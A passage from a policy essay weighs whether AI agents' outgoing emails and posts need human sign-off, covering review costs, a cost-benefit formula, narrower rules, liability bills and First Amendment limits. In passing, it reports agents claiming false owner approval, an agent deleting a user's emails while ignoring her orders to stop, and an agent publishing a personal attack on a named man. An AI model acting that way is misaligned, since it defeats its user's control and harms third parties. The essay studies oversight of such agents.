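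Recording an approver's name can achieve very little, as the debt collectors' clickers showed. The name matters if that person could have refused the message and has something to lose by approving it. An ordinary employee has no licence to lose, and an employer could blame a junior approver, so a general sign-off duty would have to keep the company liable too. The record should also come from the mail software rather than the agent. In eleven case studies, *Agents of Chaos* found that agents repeatedly misrepresented human intent and authority, so an agent's statement that its owner approved an email proves little.

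### Five thousand messages a day

If an agent sends 5,000 messages a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, the reviews take about 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. At $45 an hour per reviewer, this costs the business $7,500 a day, or $1.50 a message.

Reviewing every message looks more reasonable compared with writing the same messages by hand. At ten minutes each, 5,000 emails would take 833 hours to write, so using an agent and reviewing all its work still saves 80% of the labour. Review is harder to justify when the agent replaces a template that nobody had to reread, or when it sends messages the business would not otherwise have written, though recipients might not mind losing many of those.

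FINRA mainly objects to spending the same effort on every message. In its 2026 notice, it calls firms' review of retail communications "vital" to investor protection, but wants firms to concentrate on the riskier ones. Sarthak Gupta, who called reviewing a model's drafts one by one "theater", takes a similar view. Neither argues that agents should write to the public without supervision.

Sign-off also delays messages. If an agent's messages arise evenly around the clock but reviewers work from nine to five, a message waits more than five hours on average, even if reviewers clear the overnight queue as soon as they arrive. The delay can hurt recipients as well as senders. A fraud alert is nearly useless the next morning, and FINRA argues that faster review could bring investors more informative material. A sign-off rule could exempt urgent messages meant to protect the recipient, as the FCC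 already exempts fraud alerts from its consent rule. It could also exempt direct answers to a recipient's question, although these can contain serious errors too.

Inattention is a more serious problem because it reduces the benefit of review but not the cost. If 50 of the 5,000 messages (1%) are bad, reviewers who caught 90% of them would stop 45, at a cost of about $167 each. The doctors in the patient-message experiment missed about two-thirds of the planted errors. At that rate, reviewers would stop about 17 bad messages, at about $450 each, and the other 33 would be sent with a human's approval.

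A business can measure how often its reviewers miss errors. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them, and a business could plant faulty drafts among an agent's real ones. It could then retrain the reviewers who miss them or give those reviewers fewer messages. Reviewers might catch more errors by checking some messages carefully than by rushing through all of them.

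An agent can also fail to ask for approval. Summer Yue told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete but do nothing until she agreed. Her inbox was so large that the software condensed its record of the conversation and lost the instruction. The agent began deleting emails and ignored her messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to her computer. Deleting emails mainly harms their owner, but an agent could lose an instruction to ask before sending in the same way that this one lost hers. A sign-off rule should therefore require the mail software to hold each message until a person approves it, and should not count an instruction to the agent as compliance.

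Finally, honest senders would pay for reviewers while spammers ignored the rule, much as they ignore the robocall law, so requiring sign-off would do little against fraud. But the non-profit that runs the AI Village and the government institute whose test produced the fake accounts would presumably have obeyed the rule. Regulators who can find the sender would also have an easier time proving a missing approval than proving deception.

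Lawmakers could reach some careless operators by requiring software companies to build the hold into their products. This would work best for agents that can send messages only through one controlled mail service because, as Willison points out, other agents could open a webmail account elsewhere.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule can help decide which messages deserve a review. Review is worth it when:

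p × c × H > w + d

Here p is the chance that the message is bad, c is the chance that the reviewer catches a bad message, and H is the harm a bad message would do. The cost of the reviewer's time is w, and the cost of the delay is d. The figures below are invented for illustration, and the reviewer again costs $45 an hour.

| Message and review | p | c | H | p × c × H | w + d | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
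| Meeting reminder, two-minute read | 1% | 1/2 | $30 | $0.15 | $1.60 | No |
| Debt demand, two-minute read | 2% | 1/3 | $300 | $2.00 | $1.75 | Barely |
| Debt demand, four-minute check against the account | 2% | 4/5 | $300 | $4.80 | $3.25 | Yes |
| Public accusation against a named person, half-hour check | 5% | 9/10 | $20,000 | $900 | $25 | Yes |

A reminder with the wrong meeting time might waste someone's morning, but reviewing every reminder would be worthwhile only if the agent got more than one in ten wrong. A false accusation can do far more harm, so a half-hour check of each accusation would be worthwhile even if only one in 700 were false.

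The debt demand is a closer case. A reviewer who reads only the email can't tell whether the customer paid yesterday. Opening the account doubles the reviewer's time but catches far more errors, so it is worth the extra time. If software compared every demand with the account first, it might reduce p so much that neither human review was worthwhile. Either review would satisfy a duty that required only a person's approval, so companies would have a reason to choose the quicker one, even though it catches fewer errors.

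The sender pays w and d, but most of H falls on other people. Suppose the sender expects to bear only $30 of the $300 harm from a false demand, because most customers will complain once and give up. The four-minute check is then worth $0.48 to the sender and costs $3.25, so a sender that considers only its own costs will skip it. This is the best economic argument for some legal intervention, which could either require the review or make the sender pay for the harm. If each false demand cost the sender $500, as each unlawful robocall does, the check would be worth $8 and the sender would have a reason to do it voluntarily.

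The formula treats each message separately, which understates the value of early reviews. If someone types the wrong surcharge into the agent's instructions, the same error may appear in all 5,000 emails. A reviewer who finds it in the first email can keep it out of the rest. Reading the first 50 emails after any change to the instructions may therefore be worthwhile even if reading all of them is not. The formula also leaves out good messages that a reviewer wrongly blocks. In addition, c is likely to fall as the reviewer gets tired.

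### Rules that cover fewer messages

Lawmakers or businesses could borrow from the brokerage and robocall rules without requiring approval of every message. The table shows whether each of six such rules would give someone the chance to stop three messages before they went out: the email to Pike, a demand that an existing customer pay a bill they have already paid, and the blog post about Shambaugh.

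| Rule | Email to Pike | False debt demand | Post about Shambaugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each template, and anything outside one | Yes | Wording only | Yes |
| A person approves messages to more than 25 people | No | No | Yes |
| A person approves the first message to a stranger | Yes | No | No |
| The recipient consents and can easily opt out | Yes | Not if the customer agreed to billing messages | No |
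| A person samples messages after sending | No | No | No |
| The sender or developer is liable for harm | Only if the operator chose to check | Only if the sender chose to check | Only if the operator chose to check |

Small businesses could share approved message templates, much as brokerages can reuse material that FINRA's staff have cleared for another firm. Approval would take little time, because one person can approve text for thousands of recipients. But it would miss errors in the data inserted into the template, and fixed wording would prevent the agent from adapting its messages to each recipient, which may be what the business bought it to do.

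Approving the agent's instructions instead of each message would keep that flexibility but offer less protection. AI Weirdness notes that the instructions the operator later published for the agent that attacked Shambaugh were not obviously weird or hostile. A reviewer who read only those instructions might well have approved them.

Requiring sign-off only when a message goes to more than 25 people would focus review on messages that could mislead many people, and it would cover a post on a public website. But it would miss messages that harm one person, and an agent could avoid review by varying each email. A better rule would count everyone the agent contacts for the same purpose, although someone would have to decide which emails share a purpose.

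Another option is to require sign-off only for **first contact with a stranger**, which is close to Willison's position and to the approval system the AI Village adopted. If 4% of the 5,000 daily messages went to strangers, one person could review all 200 in under seven hours. The rule suits the email to Pike, because the mistake was writing to him at all. It misses false demands to existing customers and conversations that start politely but become abusive in the third email. It would also have missed the post about Shambaugh, because he had already dealt with the agent and the post was not addressed to him.

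Requiring the recipient's consent prevents unwanted contact with little burden on the sender, but it doesn't make messages accurate or protect the people they are about. For example, people could read the post about Shambaugh whether or not he consented to it. A strict consent rule would also stop a small business from emailing a possible customer to introduce itself, which US law now allows.

A business could spot-check its agent's messages after they are sent, as FINRA does with brokerages, but this can't stop a bad message from reaching its recipient. Reading 300 of the 5,000 messages takes ten hours. If 1% of the messages share a fault, there is about a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If the reviewer recognises only a third of faults, the chance of noticing the problem falls to about 63%. Sampling is much worse at finding a single terrible message, because the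 sample has only a 6% chance of including it.

If a company is liable for harm caused by its agents' messages but does not need approval for each one, it can choose the cheapest way to prevent that harm, whether that is a reviewer, a software check or a less capable agent. Members of Congress have recently proposed putting more of this liability on the companies that develop AI models.

Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and released draft text on 2 December (Targeted News Service). The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*,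 2026). It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

This approach has an advantage in a case like Shambaugh's, because a victim can usually find the developer of a well-known model even if the operator is anonymous. The developer could then make its model refuse to publish personal attacks, or require products that use the model to hold such attacks for approval.

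But if an operator orders an agent to harass someone, the harassment is not "unintended", and the victim would presumably have to rely on other laws. If an operator asks for acts of kindness and the agent sends hundreds of emails, it is debatable whether the emails are unintended. Liability also does little about small harms. Pike lost a few minutes and got angry, and few people would sue over that unless the law set fixed damages, as the TCPA does.

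Other liability proposals have similar gaps. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, would make developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. However, it covers only catastrophic harm and exempts the businesses and users that deploy the models. A customer who received a false debt demand would have to rely on existing law, which the bill leaves in place.

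### How far the First Amendment lets the law go

The government can regulate the messages of a licensed trade more easily than those of the general public. The Supreme Court considered part of this difference in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had run an investment advisory firm until the SEC revoked its registration because of his criminal convictions, including one for misappropriating a client's money. He kept selling newsletters about stocks, and the SEC asked the courts to stop him.

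The Court ruled for Lowe without dissent. The majority held that the law on investment advisers did not cover his newsletters, because they gave all readers the same commentary rather than advice tailored to a client's needs, so it did not have to decide the constitutional question. Three justices, in an opinion by Byron White, would have relied on the First Amendment. They thought the government could license people who take charge of a client's affairs and exercise judgment for that client, but that a licensing rule restricts publishing when there is no such relationship.

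This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Rule 2210, which requires prior approval for mass promotions but not for an email to one client. The government can still regulate a brokerage's promotion more easily than Lowe's newsletter, because the promotion offers the firm's own products or services and is therefore commercial speech. An agent that writes to 10,000 clients about their individual holdings gives personal advice on the scale of an advertising campaign, so the government could rely on both grounds.

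Licensed professionals keep some First Amendment protection for their speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection, but it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct even if this incidentally affects speech.

For commercial speech, courts apply the test from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York had banned utilities from advertising to promote the use of electricity, and the Court struck down the ban. The test has four steps:

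1. The speech must concern lawful activity and not be misleading, or the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary. Later cases require a reasonable fit, not the mildest possible rule.

A sign-off duty for sales messages from AI agents would probably pass the second step, because preventing deception and protecting privacy are accepted interests. The third step is harder to pass because *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993) requires the government to show that the harm is real and that its rule will reduce it to a material degree. Lawmakers would need better evidence than FINRA's filing figures or the doctors' experiment provides. At the fourth step, a sender could argue that templates or sampling would achieve nearly as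 much with less burden.

Supporters of sign-off can cite a footnote in *Central Hudson*, where the Court suggested that New York could preview utilities' advertising campaigns and said that the usual doctrine of prior restraint might not apply to commercial speech. A prior restraint is a government order or licensing system that stops speech before publication, and courts presume it unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court refused to let a state shut down a newspaper as a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" nuisance, though the officials the newspaper had attacked could still sue for libel afterwards.

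A requirement that the sender or the sender's employee approve a message is not a classic prior restraint, because no official can refuse permission. If the requirement applied to all messages from AI agents regardless of subject, a court might treat it as a rule about the manner of speaking. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a significant interest and left people other ways to communicate. The fact that people could still write and send their own emails would help it show the latter.

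But a duty on everyone would cover a voter who uses an agent to write to neighbours about a school budget as well as a company selling insurance. In *Watchtower Bible v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Court struck down a village's rule that people needed a permit before going door to door to promote a cause. It suggested that a rule limited to commercial visits and requests for money would have been easier to defend. The case isn't an exact match, because the permit came from the village, but it shows that the Court may object to a rule against fraud when the rule also burdens ordinary political talk.

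A public register of approvers would also conflict with protections for anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A law could reduce the conflict by having senders keep a private record of the approver's name and disclose it only under a court order.

Lawmakers might limit the burden by requiring sign-off only for messages on dangerous subjects, such as accusations against named people. The formula supports that choice, but courts usually apply the strictest review to a rule that depends on a message's subject, and the rule could be struck down, as the exemption in *Barr* was. A private company has more freedom because the First Amendment restrains only the government. It can program its agent to hold every accusation for a person's approval and send meeting reminders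 without it.
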